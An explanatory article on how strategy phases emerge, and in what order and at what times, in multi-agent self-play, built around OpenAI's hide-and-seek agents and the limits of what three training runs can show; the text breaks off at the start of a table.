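# The order and timing of strategy phases in multi-agent self-play

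## What a strategy phase is and how its order and timing are measured

Multi-agent self-play trains artificial agents by having them repeatedly play a game against copies or earlier versions of themselves. Researchers have used it for backgammon, Go, chess, simulated sumo wrestling and team video games. Under this kind of training, play often changes in steps rather than improving smoothly. One side finds a strategy that wins, the other side finds an answer, and the answer makes some further strategy worth finding. In the best-known case, a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI published in 2019, the agents went through six such steps. One successful training run cannot show whether a second would produce the same steps, in the same order and after the same amount of practice.

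### Policies, self-play and the autocurriculum

A reinforcement-learning agent learns from reward, a number that it receives as the game goes on. At every step it gets an observation and picks an action. Its policy is the rule for picking, in practice a neural network. The aim of learning, as Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, write it for their agents in the video game Capture the Flag, is a policy that maximises

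$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_{t}\right]$$

Here π is the policy, r_t the reward at step t, T the number of steps in the game, and γ a number just below 1, so early reward counts slightly more than late reward. The network begins with random settings. The agents play many games, and an algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions that brought more reward than expected become more likely. An episode is one full game, and a step is one moment in it when every agent acts. A run is one complete training from scratch. Its seed is the number that fixes its random choices, such as the network's starting settings and the moves the agents try.

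Self-play settles who the opponent should be. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, explain its appeal: an agent that trains against its own past versions always has a partner of about the right strength, and by learning to exploit its own errors it forces itself to correct them. The danger is forgetting. If the newest version can no longer beat a much older one, strategies that had died out can come back, so successful projects usually train against a large and varied stock of old versions and not only the latest. (The Capture the Flag agents trained in a population of 30 different agents instead.)

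The same paper introduced the word autocurriculum. A curriculum is a sequence of challenges that a designer arranges from easy to hard. In an autocurriculum, the learners create the challenges for one another, without a designer. Leibo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a solitaire version of Go, in which a lone player on a 19 by 19 grid has to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once the player has found it there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the game into Go, which has occupied people for millennia. Graepel (2020) explains in *Automatic Curricula in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the other learners are part of each learner's environment, so its task keeps changing as their behaviour changes.

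In an invented example, a shooter and a goalkeeper train against each other in a zero-sum game. The shooter soon learns to kick low and hard at a corner, because a keeper who waits on the goal line cannot reach the ball in time. The keeper then gains by running out towards the ball, which narrows the angle. Once the keeper does this reliably, low shots stop working, and the shooter's best option becomes a chip over the keeper's head, though nobody wrote that goal into the game. The keeper's rush is a prerequisite for the chip, which the shooter had little reason to practise before, because a keeper who stays on the line can easily catch a slow, high ball.

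The keeper's response to the chip is harder to predict. It may find a new strategy, or it may go back to the line, where low shots work again and the cycle restarts. Leibo and colleagues warn that in games that work like rock-paper-scissors, an autocurriculum can repeat the same few challenges forever without adding anything new.

### Order, onset time and extent

A strategy phase, which some papers call a "stage", is a stretch of training in which one recognisable strategy dominates a team's play. In the invented game, the phases are low shots, the rush and the chip.

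Researchers decide what counts as a recognisable phase, and they do not always divide or name phases the same way. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's hide-and-seek paper, calls its first four phases running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. *SRL* (2023), a paper about software for large-scale training that used the same game, calls the same behaviours running and chasing, box lock, ramp use and ramp lock. Someone could as reasonably have split fort building into two phases, pushing boxes together and locking them in place, and counted one more. A count of phases therefore means little unless the reader knows how they were divided.

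Three properties of a run matter in every case. Its order is the sequence in which the phases first appear. Only first appearances count, because a strategy may fade and return. A phase's onset time is the amount of training before it first appears. The run's extent is how many of the known phases it reaches before it stops or stalls. Four imaginary runs of the shooter and the keeper show how far these properties can vary independently. The figures are onset times in thousands of episodes, and every run stops after one million episodes.

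| Run | Low shots | Rush | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| B | 5 | 90 | 700 |
| C | 2 | 10 | not reached |
| D | 5 | 80 | 40 |

A and B go through the same phases in the same order, but the chip takes more than ten times as long to appear in B. C is the fastest of the four at the start but the only one that doesn't reach every phase. D reaches every phase in under 100,000 episodes but in a different order, perhaps because its shooter happened to discover the chip while the keeper was still too unskilled to catch anything.

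C also provides no evidence about whether the chip comes after the rush, because nobody can tell whether it had stalled or was merely slow. The same difficulty recurs in real experiments. When OpenAI's researchers trained hide-and-seek agents with small batches (a batch is the amount of experience used for one update of the network), the agents did not reach ramp defence. The paper reports that these experiments "never converged". *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's accompanying blog post, states more carefully that they never reached that phase "in the allotted number of episodes". A missing phase may be a late one, so any claim about extent also depends on the training budget.

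Training runs can go through the same phases in the same order but with different timing. This is easiest to see outside reinforcement learning, where runs need little enough compute to repeat many times. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained networks on several tasks with 40 seeds each. They summarised the network's weights at each checkpoint with 14 statistics, then used a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints into a small number of hidden states. On CIFAR-100, a standard image-classification task, all 40 runs went through the same states in the same order, with slightly different amounts of time in each. On addition modulo 113, the runs began in one state and reached low error in another, but some went directly and others passed through one or two intermediate states. Some runs also converged thousands of epochs (passes through the training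 data) before others. These are states of a network's weights, and there was no opponent, so for strategy phases the study suggests only that a stable order on one task may not carry over to another.

### Detecting a phase

The oldest method is to watch games. Watching can reveal strategies that nobody had thought to look for, but it requires someone who can tell a strategy from a fluke. It also scales badly, since someone would have to watch games from every run at every stage of training.

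Phases can be tracked with less work by counting what agents do with objects. Baker and colleagues recorded how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents had locked, separately for the opening minutes, when only the hiders can move, and for the rest of the game. These measures rise and fall with the phases. Agents move and lock boxes more early in the game when the hiders learn to build forts, and ramps move more later in the game when the seekers learn to climb. However, one of the later strategies appears only as a slight increase in box movement, and total movement doesn't show the direction in which objects moved. The curves also climb gradually, so the onset time depends on the cutoff the analyst chooses. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem in their own setting by treating a run as converged when its accuracy first crosses a fixed threshold. Timing phases this way is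 harder because each strategy needs its own count and threshold.

Researchers can also infer the order of learning from a network's internal activity. Jaderberg and colleagues described the state of a Capture the Flag game with 200 yes-or-no features, such as "Do I have the flag?", and tested whether a simple statistical classifier could predict each answer from the agent's internal activity. If it could, they counted the agent as knowing that feature. Knowledge of the agent's own base came first, then the opponent's base and picking up the flag, and later tagging opponents and the teammate's situation. Some of this knowledge was present across many neurons after 45,000 games, but a single neuron carried it only at around 200,000 games, so either number could be counted as the onset. This method can show that the network holds information, but not that the agent's play depends on it.

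The fourth approach uses software to group similar behaviour. Jaderberg and colleagues clustered short sequences of play without labels and found recognisable tactics among the clusters. The agents picked up one of these, following a teammate who carries the flag, and then dropped it midway through training. In *Beyond Rewards* (2022), Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues built a more general tool that needs only recordings of play, and tried it on the saved hide-and-seek agents that OpenAI had released. Its clusters closely matched the labels that OpenAI's experts had given those agents. This is decent evidence that the human labels track real differences in behaviour, but it doesn't show whether a new run would produce the same behaviours in the same order.

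None of these methods uses the most obvious measurement, the reward, because it can stay flat while agents are learning. In hide-and-seek, the hiders receive +1 at each step while all of them are out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers receive the opposite. If both teams improve at the same rate, the reward doesn't change, just as it wouldn't if neither team improved. A team's reward can even fall after it learns something useful. Baker and colleagues found that the hiders' reward kept falling after they had discovered their last defence, probably because teams of one or two hiders often lack the time to carry it out. Agents can also earn similar rewards by behaving differently. Omidshafiei and colleagues ran 50 independent trials of a toy task in which three agents each earn reward by climbing any of three hills, and found two trials with similar final rewards in which the agents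 had climbed different hills.

Skill ratings such as Elo, a chess system that estimates strength from wins and losses, do better because they compare an agent with its earlier versions. They can show that the agent has improved, but not whether it found a new strategy, which would mark a phase boundary, or got better at the old one.

### Episodes, steps, updates and hours

An onset time needs a unit, and papers use at least four. Baker and colleagues report that their standard set-up took 132.3 million episodes to reach ramp defence. An episode of hide-and-seek lasts 240 steps, so

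$$132.3 \text{ million} \times 240 = 31{,}752 \text{ million}$$

or about 31.7 billion steps, which is the paper's own figure (it calls them frames). The same training took 34 hours. That works out at some 930 million steps an hour, or roughly 260,000 a second, a speed that is possible only because many computers simulate games side by side.

Episodes convert directly into steps if every episode has the same length, but converting them into network updates requires details of the training setup. The standard batch was 64,000 chunks of ten steps each, or 640,000 steps, and the software could use a chunk in up to four rounds of optimisation, each consisting of 60 smaller updates. Training time in hours depends on the hardware and the batch size. In OpenAI's tests, larger batches cut the hours steeply but barely changed the number of episodes, at least for batches of 32,000 chunks or more. Within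 that range, two runs with different batch sizes can reach ramp defence after nearly the same number of episodes but very different numbers of hours.

Comparing match or episode counts between games is even less reliable. A Capture the Flag match lasts five minutes, so 200,000 of those matches can't be compared directly with 132.3 million episodes of hide-and-seek. A safer measure is the ratio between the times at which a phase appeared in two runs of the same set-up, with the unit stated.

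### Path dependence

If the phases come in the same order every time, earlier runs help predict later ones. Someone who has seen ramp use follow fort building in a few runs can expect it in the next, even without knowing when it will happen. If the order depends on chance, the final agents may differ from run to run in ways nobody intended.

The usual name for this is path dependence. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the Alignment Forum, defines it as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. The post divides it into properties that might vary separately. These include how much the final models differ when only the seed changes, how much they differ after a small change to the set-up, and how well the model halfway through training predicts the finished one. In the post's extreme case, what a network learns early varies from run to run,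 shapes everything afterwards and never disappears.

A variable order does not by itself make the outcome path-dependent. One of the post's diagrams shows a model learning two things in either order and ending up in the same place, and the addition runs of Hu and colleagues similarly reached low error by different routes. Chance has more room to affect the outcome in self-play, because what one team learns first changes what the other team has reason to learn next. According to the post, a check in the middle of training should be a good guide to the final model when path dependence is high. But in self-play later phases often overturn earlier ones, so inspecting the fort builders would not reveal that seekers will later climb over the wall unless the order of phases was already known from other runs.

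People disagree about how much the course of training depends on chance. In the discussion under the post, one commenter would have bet on essentially no path dependence for most current architectures. Another pointed out that different seeds give quite different results in almost any reinforcement-learning paper, and doubted that one answer holds for all of machine learning. The experiments of Hu and colleagues support that doubt. When they removed two standard stabilising components from the image classifier, runs that had all followed one path began to vary. When they stabilised training on the arithmetic tasks, the runs became less sensitive to the seed. Only the training had changed, not the tasks, so a finding that phases come in a fixed order applies to a game together with a particular training set-up.

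## The six phases of OpenAI's hide-and-seek

Hide-and-seek is a good first case because its phases are easy to tell apart. Even a viewer who knows nothing about neural networks can see the difference between a team that runs away and one that walls itself in with boxes. Baker and colleagues published the final version of their paper in 2020 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their evidence that the phases occur in a set order comes mainly from three training runs.

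### The rules

Each game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers. The arena contains three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them elongated, and two movable ramps. The program also generates random walls and rooms, which agents cannot move. The play area is a square 18 metres across, and an agent that goes too far outside it loses 10 points. A physics engine called MuJoCo calculates how the agents and objects move and collide.

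An agent is a sphere that chooses at every step how to push and turn itself, whether to grab, and whether to lock. Grabbing attaches the agent to the nearest object for as long as it keeps choosing to grab, so it can drag a box across the floor. Locking fixes an object in place, and only the team that locked it can unlock it. Without this rule, a seeker could unlock the wall of a fort and pull it away. Grabbing and locking work only on objects that are close by and in front of the agent.

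An agent knows the position, speed and size of an object or another agent only if it lies within a 135-degree cone in front of the observer and nothing blocks the view. Thirty range sensors around the agent's body measure the distance to whatever is nearby. The agent also knows which team each agent belongs to and how much preparation time remains.

During the preparation phase, the first 96 of a game's 240 steps, the seekers can't move and neither team receives a reward. In each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiding team gets +1 if all its members are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them. A team that stays hidden throughout therefore scores 144. If a seeker sees one hider for the first 30 of those steps and then loses sight of it for good, the team scores 114 − 30 = 84. Two hiders gain nothing by building a fort that leaves the third outside while a seeker can see the third.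 The reward doesn't depend directly on boxes or ramps.

### One network for both teams

In the reported experiments, a single policy network plays every agent on both teams. Each agent runs the network separately, with its own memory and observations, and the observations include which team it is on. "The seekers learn to use ramps" therefore means that the shared network changes how it plays as a seeker. Practice at dragging boxes as a hider may well help the same network drag ramps as a seeker. Baker and colleagues also tried giving each agent its own network. Those agents went through the same six phases but needed more games.

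The training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far any one update can change the policy. A second network, the critic, predicts future reward, which the algorithm uses to estimate whether an action turned out better than expected. During training, the critic receives the complete state of the game, including objects that the agents can't see. It doesn't choose actions, so the agents never get this extra information during a game. Unlike the Capture the Flag project, hide-and-seek did not need a population of different agents or an evolutionary search for useful rewards.

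### From chasing to surf defence

At first the agents scurry forwards and backwards, "like confused toddlers" in the words of Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. The seekers then learn to chase the hiders, and the hiders learn to run away, both crudely. Running is a poor defence because a hider in the open remains visible, so the hiders need something that blocks the seekers' view.

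After about 25 million episodes, the hiders start to build forts. They push boxes together or against existing walls and lock them in place during the preparation phase, while the seekers can't interfere. They also divide the work, often with each hider bringing its own box. A seeker on the ground can't see into a finished fort or unlock its boxes, so better chasing doesn't help.

The seekers take another 75 million episodes to learn to drag a ramp to the fort, climb it and jump inside. Both ramps had been in the arena since the first game, but seekers had less to gain from climbing before the hiders built forts. The delay probably has to do with how late the reward comes. A seeker has to fetch the ramp, bring it to the right wall, let go and climb. It gets no reward for moving the ramp only part of the way, and it may earn nothing until it sees a hider.

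The hiders respond to ramp use after about 10 million more episodes. Before building, they move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. They probably learn this quickly because they can already drag and lock boxes. Pictures in Quanta Magazine also show hiders pulling the ramps inside the fort. Both tactics serve the same purpose, and the researchers count them as one phase, ramp defence, though a stricter count could separate them.

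After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learn to bring a box to one of the two ramps that the hiders have locked far from the fort, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort. The researchers call this box surfing, and it works because of a quirk in how the simulator lets agents push themselves. Seekers need this strategy only when the ramps are locked, because otherwise they can drag a ramp to the fort.

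In surf defence, the last known strategy, the hiders lock every unused box before building the fort, so that the seekers have nothing to ride. They have only 96 steps to lock these boxes, keep the ramps out of use and build the fort.

In this account, each strategy makes the next one worth learning. Some evidence for it comes from agents that trained in the same kind of environment but were rewarded for reaching situations they had rarely or never been in, a common way of encouraging exploration. OpenAI describes these agents as moving objects around without apparent direction, and their interactions with them became less meaningful as the researchers used a more detailed description of the situation. This makes it likely that competition leads agents to build things, but it doesn't establish that forts in particular lead to ramp use. A direct test would be to train seekers against hiders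 that never learn to do more than run away, and see whether the seekers still learn to use ramps.

### When the phases began

The table gives the onset times that Baker and colleagues report. Where they report only the gap since the previous phase, that gap is added to the previous phase's onset time. Their text gives no onset time for surf defence, so that figure comes from Quanta Magazine.

| Phase | Team that changes its play | Onset (millions of episodes) | Wait since previous phase |
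|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | both | early in training | – |
| Fort building | hiders | about 25 | about 25 |
| Ramp use | seekers | about 100 | 75 |
| Ramp defence | hiders | about 110 | 10 |
| Box surfing | seekers | 380 | 270 |
| Surf defence | hiders | 458 | 78 |

The phases came at very uneven intervals. Ramp defence followed ramp use within 10 million episodes, and then no new phase appeared for 270 million. The standard run played 132.3 million episodes in 34 hours, and at that speed 270 million would have taken nearly three days.

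The researchers originally believed that ramp defence would be the last phase. Baker told Quanta Magazine that box surfing was a surprise, unlike the first four strategies. If the team had stopped training at 300 million episodes, their paper would have accurately described four phases, and readers would not have known that the same agents could learn two more strategies with more training.

The same caution applies to the number six. The published plots end at 500 million episodes, only about 40 million after surf defence began. The agents had already gone 270 million episodes without a new phase and then found one, so 40 million episodes without another is weak evidence that there is no seventh. Baker and colleagues write that "as many as" six strategies emerge, which allows for runs that reach fewer.

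The onset times are also less precise than the table suggests. The figures in the paper's narrative add up to about 110 million episodes for ramp defence, but elsewhere in the paper Baker and colleagues state that the standard set-up needed 132.3 million. The difference, about 22 million, is twice the reported gap between ramp use and ramp defence. The narrative may refer to the first signs of a behaviour, and the larger number to the point at which it was established. Box surfing has a smaller discrepancy, with 380 million episodes in the paper and "almost 390 million" in the magazine. Neither discrepancy affects the order of the phases, but a difference of up to about 20% between another run's onset time and the hide-and-seek figure may reflect this ambiguity alone.

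### Reading the phases from object counts

Baker and colleagues could follow the phases without watching every game by tracking how agents moved and locked objects. They measured movement as the greatest distance, in metres, that any single box or ramp travelled.

Most phases correspond to a rise in one of these curves. *AutoDIME* (2022), a paper about training programs to choose the starting layout of multi-agent games, shows most clearly why ramp movement is a sign of ramp use. In its simpler hide-and-seek arena, the seekers have to drag the ramp to wherever the hiders have barricaded themselves, so the average distance the ramp moves goes up. Ramp movement during preparation is a particularly clear sign of ramp defence, because the seekers can't move then and only the hiders could have moved the ramp.

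Other phases are harder to identify from the object counts. Box surfing barely changes them. Surf defence increases the number of boxes locked during preparation, but fort building has already raised that number. If the hiders in some run started locking every box early on for another reason, the run would appear to have reached surf defence without box surfing. Running and chasing involves no objects, so it doesn't affect the counts. The counts alone are enough to reconstruct the middle of the sequence with fair confidence, but being sure of the beginning or end requires watching games.

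Reward is a less reliable sign that a phase has begun. In the *AutoDIME* run, the hiders' reward spiked when they first barricaded themselves and rose again after around 40 million episodes, when they learned to drag the ramp away. But surf defence brought no such rise in OpenAI's runs, probably because small teams run out of time.

A lone hider facing nine boxes has fewer than 11 steps for each, including the time to walk between them, and it must also build a fort. Larger teams can share the work, but teams of two locked only 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three only 36% more. The extra hiders may get in each other's way, or there may be few boxes left to lock. Because the games mix team sizes, the hiders' average reward includes many games in which they have too little time for the defence to work, while the seekers can surf in any game where they find a free box. This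 phase is therefore not visible in the reward alone.

### What three runs can show

Baker and colleagues plot the reward and the object counts as averages over three runs, with a dotted line for each run. They overlay one set of six phases on the object-count plots and give one onset time per phase in the text, with no separate times for each run. It is reasonable to infer that all three runs went through the phases in the same order, but the paper does not report the order for each run.

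Averaging across runs makes timing hard to judge. Suppose the seekers begin to use ramps at 60 million episodes in one run, 100 million in another and 140 million in a third, and ramp movement jumps by three metres each time. The average then rises by one metre at each of those points. A reader who saw only the average would think the change was gradual and centred on 100 million episodes, although every run changed suddenly and only one did so at 100 million.

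Averaging across runs can also blur the order. The reported gap between ramp use and ramp defence is only 10 million episodes. If the three runs differ in timing by more than that, hiders in a fast run lock ramps away before seekers in a slow run have learned to use them. The averaged curves for the two behaviours then rise together and do not show which came first within any single run. The order is still believable here because hiders have little reason to lock up ramps that no seeker uses. For strategies without such an obvious connection, the individual curves would be needed to establish the order.

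Suppose, though, that all three runs did follow the same order. Let *p* be the share of all runs of this set-up, across every possible seed, that follow it. If the runs are independent, the chance that three out of three do so is *p*³. With *p* at 0.3, that would happen only 2.7% of the time, so three matching runs are good evidence that *p* is higher than 0.3. With *p* at 0.5, it would happen 12.5% of the time, which is hardly remarkable. The usual 95% standard rejects every value of *p* that would make the result less than 5% likely. The lowest value that survives is

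$$p = 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.37$$

In other words, three matching runs are compatible with an order that most runs do not follow. For *n* matching runs without an exception, the lower bound is 0.05 to the power 1/*n*, which rises slowly:

| Matching runs, no exceptions | 95% lower bound on the share that follow the order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Supporting the claim that at least 95% of runs follow the order takes 59 matching runs in a row. The researchers stopped at three, probably because of the time required. At 34 hours each, running 59 only as far as ramp defence would occupy the same computers for about 12 weeks, and running them all to box surfing would take about eight months.

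The 37% bound may be too high, because it assumes that the researchers specified the order before looking at the runs. If they took the order from one run and then checked whether the others matched, only two runs count as tests, and the bound drops to 0.05^(1/2), or about 22%. The right figure is probably between the two. The researchers already knew the general pattern, because they had seen skills appear in sequence in an earlier version of the environment. But box surfing surprised them, so they can hardly have predicted all six phases in order.

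Six phases can come in 720 different orders. If every order were equally likely, the chance that two further runs would both repeat the order of an earlier one would be 1 in 720², or about 1 in 518,000. Three matching runs would be overwhelming evidence against a purely random order, but they would do little to rule out an order that holds in only two runs out of three, because three matches would then occur about 30% of the time. An order that usually holds is much more plausible than a purely random one, and it matters more for predicting the next run from past ones.

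Other runs provide some evidence, but they can't simply be added to the count. The agents with separate networks reached all six phases, though Baker and colleagues don't report how many such runs they made. The progression in *AutoDIME* comes from a single seed, covers only the first four phases and took place in a different arena, where a program chose the starting positions of the boxes and the ramp. If its order matches, that suggests the sequence is robust to changes in the set-up, but it is little evidence of how often the original set-up would depart from the order, which is all the calculation above concerns.

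### Testing agents from each phase

The sequence of phases looks like steady progress, since by the end the agents handle objects in ways they could not at the start. To check whether the agents were also becoming more capable outside the game, Baker and colleagues designed five tests with the same kinds of objects and the same controls as hide-and-seek, and trained the agents further on each one.

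Three of the tests concern memory and navigation:

- In object counting, the agent stays in one spot and watches six boxes slide left or right until a wall hides them, and must then report how many went each way.
- In "lock and return", it has to find a box among several rooms, lock it and go back to where it started.
- In "sequential lock", it has to lock four boxes in a particular order that it must discover by trying.

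The other two are building tasks, one of which requires placing boxes on marked spots and the other enclosing a cylinder in a shelter.

Agents pretrained on hide-and-seek did slightly better than agents trained from scratch on three of the five test tasks: lock and return, sequential lock, and placing boxes on marked spots. They did not do better at building shelters, even though they build shelters in almost every game of hide-and-seek. OpenAI suggests that the network's skills are entangled, so it can't easily separate the skill of moving a box precisely from the situation in which it learned to do so.

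The researchers then repeated the tests with agents taken from each of the six phases. Agents from later phases did better on the two navigation tests, which the researchers took as a sign that memory improves with training. Performance on the building tasks had no clear relation to the phase. Agents from some phases counted objects better than agents from later ones. Testing only the final agents, from the surf defence phase, could therefore miss an ability that appeared earlier and then faded.

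## What changed the timing and number of phases in hide-and-seek

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in altered versions of hide-and-seek. They changed how much experience went into each update, how much the arena varied, what the networks received as input, how locking worked and the aim of the game. The standard set-up took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach ramp defence, the fourth of the six phases. When the researchers timed altered versions of the original game, they did so only up to ramp defence, so these experiments provide much less evidence about box surfing and surf defence.

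### Batch size

Besides the standard batch of 64,000 chunks of ten steps, the researchers tried 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 128,000 chunks.

With the standard batch halved to 32,000 (320,000 steps), reaching ramp defence took only slightly more episodes but many more hours. The standard run got there in about 50,000 batches of 640,000 steps, and the same number of steps would fill about 99,000 of the smaller batches. Extra computers can speed up the games, but the updates have to happen one after another because each starts from the network the previous one produced.

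With batches of 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, the agents did not reach ramp defence. A likely reason is that small batches contain too few of the rare accidents that teach agents something new. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one chunk in 5,000 shows a seeker accidentally going up a ramp and over a wall. A batch of 64,000 contains about 13 such chunks on average and almost always has at least one. A batch of 8,000 contains 1.6 on average, and about one batch in five has none. The small batch is mostly unrelated play, which can obscure the slight push towards using ramps.

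The paper and OpenAI's blog post describe these runs differently, and neither gives the number of episodes after which the researchers stopped them. They may have stopped partly because of the computing time. If the hours grow in proportion to the number of updates, a run with 8,000 chunks would need about 270 hours, or 11 days, to process the experience that the standard run processed in 34 hours. But the number of episodes needed hardly changed between 128,000 and 32,000 chunks, so a failure at 16,000 looks like a sharp drop in learning rather than a run stopped slightly too early. It is still unknown whether the agents would have succeeded with five times as much experience or not at all.

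Network size may also matter. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI and DeepMind teach AI to work as a team*, increasing the network from 0.5 million to 5.8 million parameters made learning 2.2 times as efficient, which would mean fewer than half the episodes. The published paper omits this result, although a caption in its appendix mentions "varying batch and model sizes".

### Randomising the arena

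Environment randomisation means varying the layout, the objects and the team sizes from one training game to the next. In the standard game, nearly everything varies. Baker and colleagues removed the variation step by step while keeping the batch size constant, and counted the phases that appeared.

| Players per team | Boxes | Box shape | Starting positions | Walls | Phases reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
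| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

Varying the arena helps even though it gives the agents more situations to master. The researchers' explanation starts from how hard tool use is to discover, because only a very specific set of actions leads to more reward. Variation sometimes shortens the sequence of actions needed. In one game, a box may start beside a room's only doorway, so that a single shove closes it. Suppose an untrained hider makes the right move one time in ten, and a typical layout needs four right moves in a row. In that layout, the hider succeeds once in 10,000 games. If just 1% of layouts need only one right move, those layouts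 alone produce one success per 1,000 games, ten times the rate in typical layouts. Once the hider has learned to close the easy rooms, it has a reason to try the harder ones.

The table supports this explanation less well than it first appears to. With random walls, every phase still appeared when the team size and the number and shape of the boxes were fixed. Without walls, two phases disappeared even when everything else varied, and four disappeared when there was only one player per team. Walls add variety, but hiders also use them to build shelters. A hider in a room may need only one or two boxes to shut itself in, while a hider on an open floor has to make every side of the fort from boxes, within 96 steps and perhaps alone. The agents without walls may therefore have had a harder task as well as a less varied one. Walls that stay in the same place in every game would separate the two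 explanations, but none of the seven settings has them. No setting combines walls with fixed starting positions either.

In the poorer settings, the hiders sometimes learned to run away while keeping a box between themselves and the seeker as a moving shield. A shield is easier to discover than a fort, because one box already blocks some of the seeker's view, whereas a half-built fort may hide nobody. It is also weaker, since it protects only one side and the hider has to keep turning it towards the seeker. This defence does not seem to lead to ramp use, because seekers have little use for a ramp against a hider in the open.

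This also complicates the count. If the second of the "2 stages" in some rows is the shield, those agents' second phase was not the standard one, fort building. The six phases in the one-against-one rows are also hard to interpret. A lone hider probably often lacks the time for a complete surf defence, so it may have locked only some of the boxes, and the researchers don't say how much locking they required before counting the sixth phase.

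### What the critic receives

The critic computes a value function, V(s), its prediction of the total future reward from situation s. Comparing the prediction before and after an action shows whether the action helped:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

As before, r_t is the reward at step t and γ the discount on later reward. A positive δ makes the action more likely in future. The full method also adds the δ of later steps, giving less weight to later ones. During the preparation phase every reward is zero, so the immediate feedback on building a fort or hiding a ramp comes entirely from changes in V.

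Baker and colleagues compared the standard critic, which they call omniscient because it receives the full state of the game, with a masked critic, which receives only what the agent itself can observe. This could matter for ramp defence, as an invented example shows. A hider locks one ramp at the edge of the arena. If a teammate has already locked the other ramp, the fort is safe and the expected reward rises from 40 to 90. If the other ramp is still free, the seekers will use it, and the expected reward stays at 40. An omniscient critic gives a δ of about +50 in the first case and about 0 in the second. The hider usually can't observe the far ramp, so a masked critic has to predict something in between, say 65, and gives +25 in both cases, which is too low when both ramps are locked and too high when one is still free.

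Agents trained with the masked critic reached ramp use after 89.2 million episodes and 22.1 hours, compared with 76.6 million episodes and 19.7 hours for agents trained with the omniscient critic. This was a modest delay of 16% in episodes, but with the same computing budget the masked-critic agents never reached ramp defence. The researchers conclude that the omniscient critic is critical "at the given scale". That qualification is sensible because a larger batch might make up for a noisier critic.

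The experiment also gives another timing for ramp use, apparently in the standard set-up. Ramp use appeared after 76.6 million episodes and ramp defence after 132.3 million. Both figures work out at 3.9 million episodes an hour, which suggests the same configuration and possibly the same run. On these figures, the hiders took about 56 million episodes to learn to defend against ramp use. The gap is 10 million in the paper's narrative, so its length is much less certain than it appears there.

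### Attention, locks and long boxes

The network must condense a list of objects and players, whose length varies from game to game, into a fixed set of numbers. A pooling network processes each item separately and then averages the results. The standard network uses self-attention, which first lets the representation of each item depend on the others, so that a box can be represented as "the box next to the ramp". With about the same number of parameters, the pooling network needed 145.4 million episodes to reach ramp defence, 10% more than the standard network, but took 30.8 hours, 9% less, because each of its updates requires less computation.

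Two rule changes had a much larger effect, although Baker and colleagues give no figures for them. They report that changing the minimum number of elongated boxes, or having locks belong to individual agents instead of teams, can drastically increase the experience that the agents need. A long box blocks more of a seeker's view, so a fort needs fewer of them. With individual locks, a hider presumably can't release a box that a teammate has locked in the wrong place, so one mistake can spoil the fort for all the hiders.

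### The quadrant map

A smaller arena, built mainly for illustration, has a single room in the lower right corner with one or two doors, and only the position of the doors changes between games. Two cubic boxes start inside the room, one ramp starts inside or outside, and the seekers always start outside. Agents can lock the boxes but not the ramp.

Chasing came first, then hiders blocking the doors with the boxes, then seekers dragging the ramp to the outer wall and jumping in. The hiders could not lock the ramp away, so during the preparation phase they pulled it into the room and then closed the doors. In one recorded game, one hider fetches the ramp while the other drags a box out of a corner and passes it to its partner. This fourth phase serves the same purpose as in the standard game but takes a different form, so anyone looking only for locked ramps would miss it. Agents reached four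 phases on this map even though its walls never move, which is some evidence that walls help because they are useful, not only because they vary.

The sequence probably ends at four phases on this map because the seekers have nothing left to climb or ride once the only ramp is inside the room and both boxes are locked in the doorways.

Ortega and Rodríguez (2019), in *OpenAI*, a student report on the project, give timings for a "simple environment" whose description matches this map. They place chasing in the first 2.69 million episodes, door blocking from 2.69 to 8.62 million, ramp use from 8.62 to 14.5 million, and ramp defence from 14.5 to 43.4 million. If each range begins when the strategy first appears, the three later phases arrived roughly 8 to 12 times sooner than in the standard game. If each range ends when the agents have mastered the strategy, they arrived only about 2.5 to 7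 times sooner. The figures are second-hand, but on either reading a smaller arena greatly speeds up the same four phases.

### Food inside the fort

Hiders normally build wherever they can hide best. To test whether another incentive would change where they build, Baker and colleagues placed five food pellets close together near the centre of the arena. After the preparation phase, a hider near a visible pellet earns the whole team +1 per step for each pellet, but only while the seekers can't see any hider. Running for the food in the open therefore earns no food reward, and the best plan is to build the fort around the pellets.

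The hiders learned to do this, and the first four phases appeared in their usual order. The amount of food eaten fell while the seekers were learning to chase, rose when the hiders built forts, levelled off when the seekers began to use ramps and rose again with ramp defence. It therefore marks the phases more clearly than the hiders' reward does in the standard game. The plots for this variant end at 400 million episodes, only slightly past the 380 million at which box surfing appeared in the standard game, so they can't show whether food prevents the last two phases.

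In a harder variant, the single pellet disappears when a hider comes close and reappears somewhere else within a central square. A fort that covers only part of the square leaves the hiders without food for much of the game. The arena has no walls at all, and three hiders play two seekers with eight elongated boxes. The size of the square made a large difference:

| Side of the food square, as a share of the arena's side | Share of the arena's area | What the hiders learned |
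|---|---|---|
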